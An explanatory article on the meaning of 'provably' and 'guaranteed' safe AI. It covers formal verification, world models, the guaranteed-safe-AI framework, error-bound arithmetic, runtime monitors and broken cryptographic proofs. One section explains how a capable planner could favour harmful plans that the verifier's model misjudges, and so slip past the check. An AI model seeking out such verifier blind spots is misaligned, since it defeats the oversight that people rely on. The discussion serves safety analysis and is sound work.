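# What "provable" and "guaranteed" mean in claims about AI safety

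## What does it mean to call an AI system provably or guaranteed safe?

To call an AI system "provably safe" or "guaranteed safe" is to claim that a mathematical argument, or something close to one, shows the system will not do a particular kind of harm. This is a stronger claim than saying that it tested well. The practice is older than modern AI. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (2026), a paper on software as a medical device, dates the earliest safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe) built on proof to around 1990. Its examples of verified software come from driverless trains on the Paris Métro and a nuclear shutdown system in Ontario. Researchers have since applied these terms to robots, neural networks and plans for controlling very capable AI, and companies and regulators use them too.

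The claims behind the words differ widely in strength. Compare these three:

- "The program never writes outside its memory."
- "The classifier's answer cannot change within this radius."
- "The chance of harm is below 1%."

The sentence about memory covers every run of the program, but it doesn't specify who calls the program, with what inputs, or on what machine. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) examines such claims in OSS-Verify, a project of the AI company Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem in which an AI agent writes proofs that open-source libraries do not crash. Each theorem concerns one fuzz harness, a short driver program that feeds random bytes to a library, and it holds for inputs smaller than 64 MB on a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. Lim and colleagues give a small example library whose harness reads from a buffer once. OSS-Verify can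 correctly prove that this harness never crashes. The library still has a bug, because a legal program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte buffer runs 16 bytes past the end.

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to inputs, such as photographs of road signs. The radius measures how much someone can alter one input, for example by changing the brightness of its pixels, before the label could change. It must be calculated separately for each photograph. The claim also doesn't cover whether the label was correct. A classifier that labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, and still does so after every small alteration, satisfies the claim.

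The 1% has no stated unit. If it means 1% per day, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one harmful event in a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97%. The sentence also omits what is random. The probability could come from the choice of user or from random numbers the algorithm generates, or it could be someone's degree of belief about how the world works, with no physical randomness involved.

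### A speed limiter on a robot arm

Suppose a robot arm moves at up to 1 metre per second, and a separate program, the speed limiter, slows it to 0.25 metres per second when a person comes near. The engineers want the arm to be slow by the time anyone can touch it. The *specification* is a precise version of that requirement: whenever the arm and a person are in contact, the arm's speed is at most 0.25 m/s.

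To show that the limiter meets it, they need a *world model*, a mathematical description of the surroundings and of how the arm's actions affect them. Theirs has few parts. No part of a person moves faster than 1.6 m/s. The sensor misjudges distance by at most 5 cm. Whenever the arm is moving fast, the last reading that permitted this is at most 0.4 seconds old: 0.1 for sensing and 0.3 for braking. (The 0.25 and 1.6 come from machine-safety standards; the other numbers are for illustration.)

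Now suppose the limiter slows the arm at any reading of 1.10 m or less. If the arm is moving fast, the last reading exceeded 1.10 m, so the true distance was then more than 1.05 m. In 0.4 seconds the person covers at most 0.64 m and the arm at most 0.40 m, for a total of 1.04 m. That leaves more than a centimetre between them, so nobody is touching a fast arm. This argument is a *proof*, a chain of steps that each follow from the assumptions or from earlier steps. *Formal verification* means constructing a machine-checkable proof that a model of a system meets its specification. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) also limits its claim to models, saying that mathematics can prove that "at least models of" a program behave as expected.

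The *verifier* is the procedure that establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In this example, a few lines of arithmetic are enough. Because a real arm has several joints and a real person has several limbs, *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) uses a program instead. In each control cycle, the program computes the regions that each link of the robot and each part of the person's body could reach, and checks whether the robot's regions overlap the person's. In general, nobody can compute these regions exactly, so the program computes larger ones that contain them, called an *overapproximation*. If the larger regions don't overlap, neither do the true ones. This makes the method *sound*, meaning that whatever it declares true is true in the model. Because the regions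 are enlarged, the arm sometimes slows for a person who was never going to reach it. Soundness doesn't protect against a hand that moves at 3 m/s, because the model assumes that hands never move that fast.

The proof also assumes that the sensor and brakes work and that the processor executes the limiter as written. The hardware, tools and unproved code on which a proof depends make up its *trusted base*, which is never empty, as *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) acknowledges about its own results. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the trusted base of a well-known verified operating-system kernel: about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, the hardware, and any device that can write to memory directly. Faults in a trusted base do occur in practice. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found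 a bug* reports a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, a proof assistant and programming language, on which a verified compression library depends.

Even if the proof and trusted base are flawless, the arm may hurt someone because the specification may be wrong. Thumm and colleagues point out that a heavy robot can exceed safe contact forces at 0.25 m/s, the limit in a reduced-speed mode of the industrial robot standard. At a fixed speed, kinetic energy (½mv²) is proportional to mass, so an arm ten times as heavy hits with ten times the energy. Their specification instead limits the energy at contact, based on the body part and whether the robot could trap the person against something.

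### The three components of guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines *guaranteed safe AI* (GS AI) as a family of approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, and proposes it for systems up to and beyond human ability. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable, and the world model describes how the AI's outputs cause effects. The verifier provides a certificate, which others can audit, that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The world model allows the safety claim to cover outcomes, such as whether a piece of medical advice leads to an injury, rather than only how the AI's outputs depend on its inputs. The paper also grades each component by the safety it would give.

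The guarantee they seek holds only "relative to the world model". *Epistemic Traps* (2026) objects that if the model is fundamentally wrong, a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that every method for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least puts those beliefs where people can inspect them. They add that the guarantee can account for uncertainty about the model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

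The formula can give a weak guarantee even when assumptions rarely fail. Suppose the robot arm takes ten sensor readings a second, and each reading carries a one-in-a-million chance that some assumption fails. Over an eight-hour shift, it takes 288,000 readings, and the formula guarantees only about a 75% chance of safety. The true chance may be far higher, since most failed assumptions cause no harm, but the proof no longer shows that. The value of ε also has to come from outside the proof.

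### The six fields of a guarantee

A *guarantee* is a claim that a stated property holds whenever stated assumptions hold, sometimes only with a stated probability. A full statement of one has six fields. The table gives them for the robot arm and for an OSS-Verify theorem as Lim and colleagues describe it.

| Field | Speed limiter on the robot arm | OSS-Verify theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Object proved about | A mathematical model of limiter, arm and person | One compiled program: a library together with its fuzz harness |
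| Property | Whenever arm and person touch, the arm moves at 0.25 m/s or less | The program ends normally, without memory violations or failed assertions |
| Assumptions | Person at most 1.6 m/s; arm at most 1 m/s; sensor error at most 5 cm; a permitting reading at most 0.4 s old while the arm is fast; trusted base works | The models of processor and operating system are faithful; the proof checker and its platform work |
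| Cases covered | Every motion within those limits, for any length of time | Every input under 64 MB, but only the calls that the harness makes |
| Probability, and what is random in it | None; the claim covers all cases | None; the claim covers all cases |
| Who or what checked it | Anyone who repeats the arithmetic; no outside assessor | The kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked the proof; people must still judge whether the theorem states the right thing |

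Short claims usually leave out some of these fields, and the object is easy to omit. FlashProve, an Anthropic prototype, produces cryptographic proofs that a given language model generated a given reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team proved its theorems about a protocol written in Lean, and that it does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code agree. The theorems therefore apply to the code only if the code matches the Lean protocol.

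The properties being proved vary just as much. The claim for seL4 is functional correctness, meaning that the kernel behaves exactly as its specification prescribes, which also rules out buffer overflows. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* covers some of the errors that the programming language Rust leaves undefined, including out-of-bounds access. The proofs in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) establish that encryption code computes the right answers and does not abort. They do not cover whether the code leaks secrets through its timing, which may be what a buyer most wants to know.

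### Proved, verified, certified, guaranteed, assured

Some of the confusion arises because "prove" has several meanings in English. In mathematics, to prove a statement is to derive it from axioms and assumptions. A court calls a fact proved when the evidence meets a standard such as the balance of probabilities, which allows for error. In sales, "proven technology" means only that the technology has been in use for a while.

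"Verified" can mean simply that somebody checked. In formal methods it means that something has been proved about a model, while engineers who speak of "verification and validation" include simulation and physical trials. "Certified" has two technical meanings. For researchers, a certificate is an object that anyone can check, such as a file containing a proof. In law, it is a document recording that a product or organisation passed an assessment, which may not involve a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues use both senses, writing of proof certificates for AI and of the safety certification of aircraft.

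A shop's guarantee promises a remedy if a toaster breaks, and the shop can keep that promise even if many toasters break. A mathematical guarantee offers no remedy, and it guarantees nothing where its assumptions fail. "Assured" is the most modest of the five words in technical use, though it can sound the most reassuring in conversation. *Assurance* is justified confidence, and it comes in degrees. Auditors distinguish "reasonable" from "limited" assurance, and the seL4 proof provides a lower degree of assurance for its treatment of virtual memory than for the rest.

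### Two confusions

One confusion, long familiar to cryptographers, is to mistake a proof that rests on assumptions for a fact about the world. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption scheme could also factor a large number into primes, and people called the scheme "provably secure". But *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, from the AI safety organisation MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), explains that nobody had proved that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest also soon noticed that an attacker could break the scheme much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing. Rabin's theorem was still correct, because it didn't cover that kind of attack.

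*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) examines a humanoid robot that hands objects to a person. The first formal model gave a success rate of 100%, but the robot succeeded in only 88 of 100 trials with people. The model had allowed each sensor to retry until its reading was correct, and it did not include gripper failures. After the researchers added the measured failure rates and restructured the sensors, the model also gave 88%, so the agreement is due in large part to the experiments. The robot was also required to start at restricted speed. The model could not represent speeds, and the robot violated this requirement in 20 of 98 tests.

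The other confusion is mistaking a probable or well-argued claim for a proof. The vocabulary researchers use contributes to this. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses "guaranteed safety by design" for both systems that are certain to meet their specification and systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability. Dalrymple and colleagues go further and also accept a risk estimate that would become correct if the computation ran forever. If the computation is stopped in finite time, the estimate may be good, but there is no proof of how far off it is.

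People can make the same mistake with test results. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. This overstates the evidence, because a car that averages one failure per million miles would still complete a million miles without failing about 37% of the time, if failures are independent. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes roughly three million miles without a failure. Even that figure assumes that the roads stay as they were during the test, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

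## What does a proof about a model say about the world?

A proof about a model applies to a machine only as far as the model describes that machine. Researchers have used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer control with physical motion, on ground robots, railways and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, imagines renaming the prover's input file for a bouncing ball from bouncing-ball.kyx to car.kyx and proving it. The proof would succeed, but it wouldn't make any car safer because the model in the file would still describe a ball.

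The theorem is that a ball in the model, dropped from rest at height H, always stays between the ground and H. The proof rests on the equation 2gx = 2gH − v², where x is the ball's height, v its velocity and g the strength of gravity. The equation holds at the start, when x = H and v = 0. It still holds as the ball falls or rises, because the changes in 2gx and v² cancel out. It also holds after each bounce, because the model reverses the velocity without changing its size. Since v² is never negative, x can never exceed H. Every step is correct, but a real ball loses speed when it bounces, so the equation is false for any real ball after its first bounce.

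### From the model to the machine

A safety proof establishes that everything the model allows satisfies the specification. To conclude that a deployed machine is safe, someone has to add three claims:

- Whatever the real surroundings do, the model allows it.
- Whatever satisfies the specification is acceptable to the people affected.
- The program on the machine does only what the program in the proof could do.

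If all of these conditions hold, the model allows everything the machine does, so the machine's behavior satisfies the specification and is therefore acceptable. The verifier checks none of these conditions. The blog post *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* similarly argues that a proof of software correctness gives assurance that the program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the world.

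The robot arm's model doesn't include a hand moving at 3 m/s, so the proof remains valid but doesn't apply to one. In the 0.4 seconds that the arm may need to slow down, the hand covers 1.2 m and the arm covers another 0.4 m. That is more than enough to close a gap of 1.05 m, so the hand can meet the arm while the arm is still moving at full speed.

A specification can be inadequate even if the model is perfect. The limiter's specification covers only speed, so an arm that pushes a hot soldering iron into someone's palm at 0.2 m/s satisfies it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as systems become more capable. Engineers can often find a measurable proxy that tracks harm well in normal situations, but it may stop doing so once a system optimises against it. A specification that is good enough for a simple controller may therefore be too loose for a strong planner.

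The program can also stop matching the proof. Suppose an engineer later updates the braking routine, and braking now takes 0.4 seconds instead of 0.3. The person and the arm can then cover 1.30 m before the arm is slow, and the old theorem no longer describes the machine. Arithmetic causes a subtler mismatch, because proofs about motion use real numbers and processors round them. Platzer describes a tool called VeriPhy that closes this gap with a chain of proofs, from the model in KeYmaera X down to machine code. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) uses a different method for Copilot, a language in which NASA engineers write monitoring programs for experimental drones and rovers. After the compiler runs, the paper's tool proves that the particular code the compiler produced matches the original specification.

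### Accurate without being exact

A world model must allow for everything that could happen, but it doesn't have to predict what will. This makes overapproximations useful, because they can be true without being exact. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model in which the only constraint on a temperature is that it stays below 50. That constraint holds at 20 and at 49, and if the equipment is safe at every temperature below 50, nobody needs to know the actual one. The speed limiter's model likewise permits every path a person could walk at up to 1.6 m/s, without predicting which they will take.

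A proof about a model may not hold in the real world, even if the model is a close approximation. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, whose simulator used three extra springs to imitate the soft rubber of the bat. The simulation was good enough to train a robot to beat most people, but it has no certified error bound, so a proof about the simulated ball would not carry over to a real one.

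Ammann, who co-wrote the GS AI paper, thinks overapproximation could work for much harder subjects. Nobody can predict how often someone will cough after catching a particular virus, but Ammann argues that a simpler check could guarantee that a virus can't infect people. The check compares each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and rejects the virus if any pair could let it in. It would also reject some useful gene therapies. It is sound only if every route into a cell runs through one of those pairs, which biologists would have to establish.

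A sound model may allow so much that nothing useful follows from it. In the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), Steve Omohundro illustrated this with interval arithmetic, a method that replaces each number with a range guaranteed to contain it. If x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic treats the two x's as unrelated and returns the range from −1 to 1. Splitting the input range in half and treating each half separately narrows the result to −0.5 to 0.5. Further splitting narrows it more but takes more and more computation. Another participant objected that in a large language model the ranges would grow so wide that the bounds would be useless. Omohundro conceded that bounding such networks may not be fruitful. He would rather have the AI write a simpler program, along with a proof that the program is safe, and use a small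 checker to determine whether to run it.

People are even harder to model. A commenter asked Ammann how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, so that an AI could not exploit it. Another suggested assuming that no message shorter than N bits can manipulate a person, but admitted that nobody knows a good value for N. Ammann doesn't claim to have one, and considers the approach unpromising for chatbots because natural language is too open a domain. The approach is better suited to power grids and supply chains, where the science is well understood.

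### Chance and ignorance

A model has to represent two kinds of uncertainty. In the first, the odds are known, as with a roll of a fair die. In the second, there are no defensible odds, which may be a driver's situation when predicting when the car in front will brake. Economists call this second kind *Knightian uncertainty*, after Frank Knight. Computer scientists represent it with *nondeterminism*, in which the model lists what might happen without assigning probabilities.

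In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions. If the set contains only one distribution, the model is an ordinary probabilistic one. If it contains several, the verifier must show that the specification holds for each of them.

The choice changes the resulting number. Suppose a sensor fails in 1 work cycle in 1,000, and the arm can injure a worker only if the sensor fails while the worker is reaching in. If the engineers assume that workers reach in during 1% of cycles, independently of the sensor, the model gives an injury rate of 1 in 100,000 cycles. If they instead allow the worker to reach in or not, without assigning a probability, the bound must cover the worst case and is 1 in 1,000, a hundred times weaker. However, this bound still holds if workers reach in all day, or if they reach in *because*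 the sensor has failed and the arm has stopped behaving normally, while the 1 in 100,000 figure is wrong in both cases.

### How small errors add up

Even a careful model will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that, if the model has been right at every step so far, the chance that it is wrong at the next step is at most ε. Then it is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε, at the first two with probability at least (1 − ε)², and at all n with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the model is right at every step, the proof applies and the property holds, so the property holds with at least that same probability. This is the formula that gave 75% for the robot arm's eight-hour shift.

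The *union bound* is a cruder alternative. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of at least one model error in n steps is at most nε. For a run of 10,000 steps, the two compare as follows.

| Chance of model error per step (ε) | Safety guaranteed by (1 − ε)ⁿ | Safety guaranteed by 1 − nε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
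| 0.00001 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| 0.0001 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.00005 | nothing (the formula goes below 0) |

A hundredfold increase in ε, from one in a million to one in ten thousand, takes the guarantee from 99% to 37%.

Unlike the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ, the union bound needs no assumption about how errors at different steps are related. The formula holds if errors are independent, or under the slightly weaker condition above, that the chance of error at the next step, given no errors so far, never exceeds ε. Dalrymple and colleagues ask only that the model be wrong "with probability at most ε per step", which could also mean the chance at each step taken by itself. On that reading the formula can fail. For example, suppose a part always breaks exactly once in 10,000 steps, and the break is equally likely to come at any of them. Seen from the start, the chance of a break at any given step is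 0.0001, so the formula gives at least about a 37% chance of a run without one. The true chance is zero, which is consistent with the union bound but not with the formula.

Errors can also be related in a way that makes both bounds far too pessimistic. If a constant in the model, such as the bounce of Platzer's ball, is wrong, it is wrong at every step. Suppose there is a 1% chance of such a mistake and the model is otherwise perfect. Then the guarantee is 99% for a run of any length, while (1 − 0.01)ⁿ is practically zero after 10,000 steps. For such mistakes, it makes more sense to estimate the chance of error once for the whole run.

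Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time, then verifying it again and shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode if it doesn't pass. At ε = 0.0001, a run of a hundred steps gives 99%, but a hundred such runs in a row multiply out to 37% again. The pauses help only if people use them to correct the model or to bring the system back to a state they understand better.

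*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence in an Approximate Probabilistic Context* (2017) gives a more general theorem behind the arithmetic. Suppose two probabilistic models can be matched state by state, so that their behaviour differs by at most ε at each step. Then over k steps, the probabilities they give to any sequence of events, or to any property of such sequences, differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, and some pairs of models differ by exactly that much. To apply this to a model and the real world, the limit ε has to hold in every state the system might reach, not just on average over the states it usually visits.

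### When a system searches for the errors

That condition matters most for capable systems, because they choose which situations they enter. Suppose a planner considers a million possible plans at each step, and the model is wrong about one plan in a million, independently for each. If the planner picks at random, ε is one in a million. But the chance that at least one of the million plans is wrongly modelled is about 63%. With the same model, a planner that picks a wrongly modelled plan whenever one exists has an ε of 0.63, and over ten steps the guarantee falls from 99.999% to about 0.0045%.

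A planner might favor plans whose harm the model fails to predict, even without any hostile intent, because the verifier blocks all the other harmful plans. If harmful plans tend to score well on the planner's objective, a wider search will find more that the verifier lets through.

Omohundro acknowledges the difficulty. He writes that ordinary probabilistic analysis is enough for uncertain events that an adversary can't affect, but not where the adversary can influence variables that look random. Mechanical engineers have good models of how steel beams bend, for example, but someone who tampers with the manufacture of the beams can make those models false. Another participant gives the example of the hardware that runs language models, which adds long lists of rounded numbers in no fixed order. The order slightly changes the result. This noise is normally harmless, but the participant argues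 that an adversary who controlled the order could steer the AI's output to a dangerous extent.

Omohundro proposes modeling the weak points in the assumptions as well. In terms of the two uncertainties, the model should list the possibilities for anything the system could influence, without assigning them probabilities, and ε should cover only what the system can't influence. That would restore the guarantee, but it makes the model more conservative, and somebody has to think of the weak points first. Omohundro argues from engineering examples and gives no measurements, so how fast ε grows under search is an open question, and an ε estimated from ordinary operation is not evidence of that growth rate.

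### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing software, and describes himself as a friend of formal verification. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects that with GS AI "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would still need to be convinced that the world model matches the world, and he would rather people spent that time asking directly what could go wrong and why. His example was Max Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for DNA synthesis machines, which he took to require a proof that each sequence is safe for humans. He said this would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

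Omohundro answered that they had meant something simpler. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. This version is much more feasible, and it also supports Hatfield-Dodds's description, since the board must now answer the hard question of what is safe. The restriction on the machine is still useful, because without it anyone with access to the machine could ignore the board's decisions.

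Ammann repeats the GS AI paper's reply that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world. That is true, and it answers the objection that GS AI makes assumptions at all, but it doesn't show that the assumptions of a world model are as likely to hold as those behind, say, a testing program. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would be evidence that accurate models are possible. But to carry out a plan, an AI only has to predict what will happen as it follows that plan, while a safety model has to cover whatever else the AI might do. People also can't read a model inside an AI. The GS AI paper concedes that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in modelling human behaviour.

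The paper's stronger point is that people can inspect explicit assumptions. Anyone who has dropped a ball can see that the bounce in Platzer's formula is wrong, and anyone with a stopwatch can challenge the 1.6 m/s in the robot's model. Inspection works less well for assumptions that nobody wrote down. An auditor who checks every number in the robot's model will not discover that it omits what the arm is holding. A model of medicine or of an economy would also contain far more assumptions than a few auditors could check.

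Run-time monitoring is the most direct response to the gap between model and world. A monitor compares the system's sensor readings with what the model allows, and switches control to a simpler backup when the two disagree. Platzer describes ModelPlex, a method that derives such monitors from the safety proof and proves them correct. For the bouncing ball, the monitor requires the speed after a bounce to equal the speed before it. A ball dropped from 1 m lands at about 4.4 m/s. If it leaves the ground at 3.5 m/s, the monitor reports a violation at the first bounce, although the ball then rises only to about 0.62 m and still meets the specification. Such a monitor detects that the proof no longer applies, which can happen when there is no danger.

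Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring, but in a comment on Ammann's reply he calls it "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee!" He is right about unconditional guarantees, but monitoring is useful when a guarantee is conditional, because it checks whether the condition holds. In Platzer's account, the monitor's measurements supply the part of the proof that nobody could complete in advance.

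Detection also has to come early enough. Suppose the same hand, moving at 3 m/s, starts just over 1.05 m from the arm. A reading 0.1 seconds later can show that the hand is moving faster than the model assumes. The arm then needs another 0.3 seconds to brake, but the two can meet 0.26 seconds after the hand starts. A monitor that detected the hand from 2 m away would have left enough time. Some properties offer no such warning, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) cautions that not every verified property can be monitored directly at run time. Whether a drug will harm patients ten years later is probably one that can't.

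The backup needs a separate justification. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) proves one theorem showing that the model's future behaviour is safe while the monitor's checks pass, and another showing that the backup works when they fail. But a backup proved safe in the same model may not help just after the monitor has found that model wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the backup for a self-driving car to rely on weaker assumptions about the car's surroundings and to meet a smaller specification. Ammann describes a design in which the main controller only has to stay where the backup can still recover, so the verifier only needs to look a couple of steps ahead. With a good backup, monitoring can bring the system to a safe stop when some assumptions are wrong, but not when the sensors miss the error or harm is already under way.

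*Provably Safe AI* proposes a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. Hatfield-Dodds bet one of the GS AI paper's co-authors $10,000 against $1,000 that it would not happen. To stay in the bet, the co-author needs a formally verified design and at least three physical copies by the end of 2026, and the lock must then withstand expert attempts to pick it through 2027. The co-author later put the chance of meeting the deadline below 10%, because no relevant project had started. If no lock appears, that will mostly be evidence of how little effort went into making one. The discussion of the terms is more instructive, because participants were soon asking whether an electronic key with adjustable cuts would count as a pick, and someone has to answer that before anyone can prove that the lock can't be picked.

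## How have systems with proofs failed?

Cryptographers have called systems "provably secure" since Rabin published his encryption scheme in 1979, so attackers have had decades to test such claims. The proof is usually a *reduction*, a method that turns any successful attack on the system into a solution to a mathematical problem that people believe is hard.

Rabin's reduction shows that anyone who can break his encryption scheme can also factor its public key, a number n that is the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by n, so breaking the scheme means finding square roots in this arithmetic. Suppose n is 77 and someone has a machine that finds these roots. They pick a number, say 9, square it to get 81, and give the machine the remainder, 4. In this arithmetic 4 has four square roots (2, 9, 68 and 75), and the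 machine can't determine from the 4 which one was picked. If it returns 2, the difference 9 − 2 is 7, one of the secret primes. If it returns 75, the difference is 66, which shares the factor 11 with 77. If it returns 9 or 68, the answer doesn't help, but the person can try again with a new number.

The same calculation explains Rivest's attack. A user who decrypts any message that arrives will compute square roots for an attacker. The attacker sends the 4, receives a 2, and can then calculate the key. Rabin's proof therefore shows anyone who can obtain decryptions how to find the key.

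A reduction can also be too loose to be useful. Damgård's *A "proof-reading" of some issues in cryptography* describes a reduction that turns an attack taking time T into a solution of the hard problem taking time f(T). Suppose the best known solution takes 2⁸⁰ steps. If f(T) = T, an attack must take at least 2⁸⁰ steps, unless the attacker finds a better solution. If f(T) = T², the proof only shows that an attack takes at least 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, which an ordinary computer can do in under an hour. The system may be much stronger than that, but a user who wants a higher proven minimum needs a larger key.

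### Errors in the proof

Some proofs of security are wrong. In 2007, Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme called OMS with a proof of its security. Two years later, Hwang and colleagues showed that the scheme was easy to break. The four-page proof of one theorem contained an error. MIRI gives this example, and its staff try to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" because people hear it as a 100% guarantee.

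*Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) discusses a method for checking many RSA signatures at once, whose security proof had a small gap that allowed an attack. In a simple version, a valid signature s on a message M satisfies s³ = h(M), where h is a function that turns messages into numbers and all arithmetic is modulo n. To save time, the receiver multiplies all the signatures together, cubes the product, and checks that it equals the product of all the h(M). The proof relied on the unstated assumption that no message appears twice. An attacker can take a genuine signature s, replace it with h(M′) × s, where M′ is a message that nobody signed, and add M′ to the batch three times with the signature 1. Both sides of the check gain the same factor, h(M′)³, so the receiver accepts the batch.

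OCB2 is a method of authenticated encryption, which hides a message and lets the receiver detect tampering. Its designer published it in 2004, and it entered an ISO standard in 2009. Inoue and Minematsu (2018), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, showed that an attacker who obtains the encryption of one message, and knows almost all of that message, can forge others. This attack didn't break secrecy, but Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, showed how to do that too. They traced the flaw to a component that is secure only under certain technical restrictions, which OCB2 doesn't always follow. In effect, the security argument applied a true theorem about the component to cases that didn't meet its conditions.

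Koblitz and Menezes also list ten flawed proofs for schemes of practical importance. Six of them appeared in the proceedings of Crypto and Eurocrypt, two of the field's leading conferences (they write seven, but their list shows six). The papers explaining the flaws came two to eleven years after the proofs, and in six cases at least seven years after. Koblitz and Menezes blame conference reviewing, which is rushed and usually leaves the proofs in an appendix that reviewers don't have to read. A flawed proof doesn't always mean an insecure system, since somebody may repair the proof or establish a slightly weaker result, but Koblitz and Menezes advise assuming the worst until that happens.

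### Correct proofs that missed the attack

WPA2 protected most Wi-Fi networks in 2017, when researchers published the KRACK attack on it. A device joining a network exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. The device then encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of bits computed from the key and a packet counter. Other researchers had proved both the four-message handshake and the encryption secure.

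If an attacker makes the device receive the third message again, the device reinstalls the same key and resets the counter. It then encrypts new packets with secret bits it has already used. If two packets p₁ and p₂ are encrypted with the same secret bits k, the results are c₁ = p₁ ⊕ k and c₂ = p₂ ⊕ k, where ⊕ combines strings of bits so that equal strings cancel. Combining the results cancels k and gives c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂, so an attacker who can guess one packet can read the other. The effect was worse on about 31% of Android devices at the time, which installed an all-zero key.

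KRACK contradicts neither the handshake proof nor the encryption proof. The handshake's specification required the key to stay secret, which it ordinarily did, but didn't require the device to install the key only once. The encryption proof assumes that the counter never repeats under the same key, and the handshake proof didn't establish that. The Wi-Fi standard runs to more than three thousand pages, so it's easy to miss an assumption that one proof relies on and the other doesn't establish. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* presents the first model detailed enough to detect KRACK and the first formal argument that the patches work, which together took about twelve person-months.

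Bluetooth failed because the devices used a different protocol from the one in the proof. When two Bluetooth devices pair, each sends the other a point on a curve, with coordinates x and y, and uses the point it receives to compute a shared key. Both then display a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. In Lindell's 2009 proof, the number depended on both coordinates of each point, but in real devices it depended only on the x-coordinates.

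Koblitz and Menezes describe how Biham and Neumann exploited this nine years later. Their attack replaces each y-coordinate with zero in transit. The six-digit numbers still match. A quarter of the time, the two devices' secret random numbers are both even, and both devices then compute a key of zero, which the attacker also knows. If the devices had run the protocol in the proof, the six-digit numbers would almost certainly have differed and the owner would have noticed.

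### Are the proofs still worth having?

Koblitz and Menezes (2007), in *Another look at "provable security"*, argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics often has little relevance to cryptography and leads to "confusing and misleading" papers. In their 2019 survey, they called "provable security" an oxymoron and recommended the word "argument", because people feel free to question an argument. They still think the proofs are useful, since a proof forces designers to be precise and testers can use it to see which attacks they can skip. Katz (2007), in *The Koblitz Controversy*, granted that their earlier papers made some valid points but rejected their conclusions.

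Damgård accepts that a reduction rests on an unproved assumption, may be loose, and holds only in a particular model of the attacker. He defends reductions by pointing to the mistakes designers actually make. Bleichenbacher broke an older version of PKCS#1, a standard for RSA encryption, by exploiting the error messages that the decryption program returned. The attack didn't help solve the RSA problem. Damgård argues that a reduction to RSA, even a loose one, would have excluded this attack, because any efficient attack on the standard would then also have solved the RSA problem. In his experience, design errors usually let attackers bypass the underlying hard problem in this way. He adds that a feature designers include only to make the proof work may stop an attack they haven't thought of.

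Damgård's point holds when the model gives the attacker the access that real attackers have. Rabin's scheme had a reduction, but the reduction did not cover attackers who can obtain decryptions, and Rivest found that such attackers could get around the hard problem.

Designing a system to have a security proof can also remove protection. Krawczyk redesigned the key-agreement protocol MQV so that it would have a security proof, and he dropped a check on public keys that seemed unnecessary for the proof. MQV had included the check to stop a known attack. Krawczyk's proof was flawed, and the attack worked against some versions of his protocol. Damgård defends adding whatever a proof needs, and this case doesn't refute him, but it is a good reason to keep a safeguard even when the proof seems to go through without it.

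### Verified software

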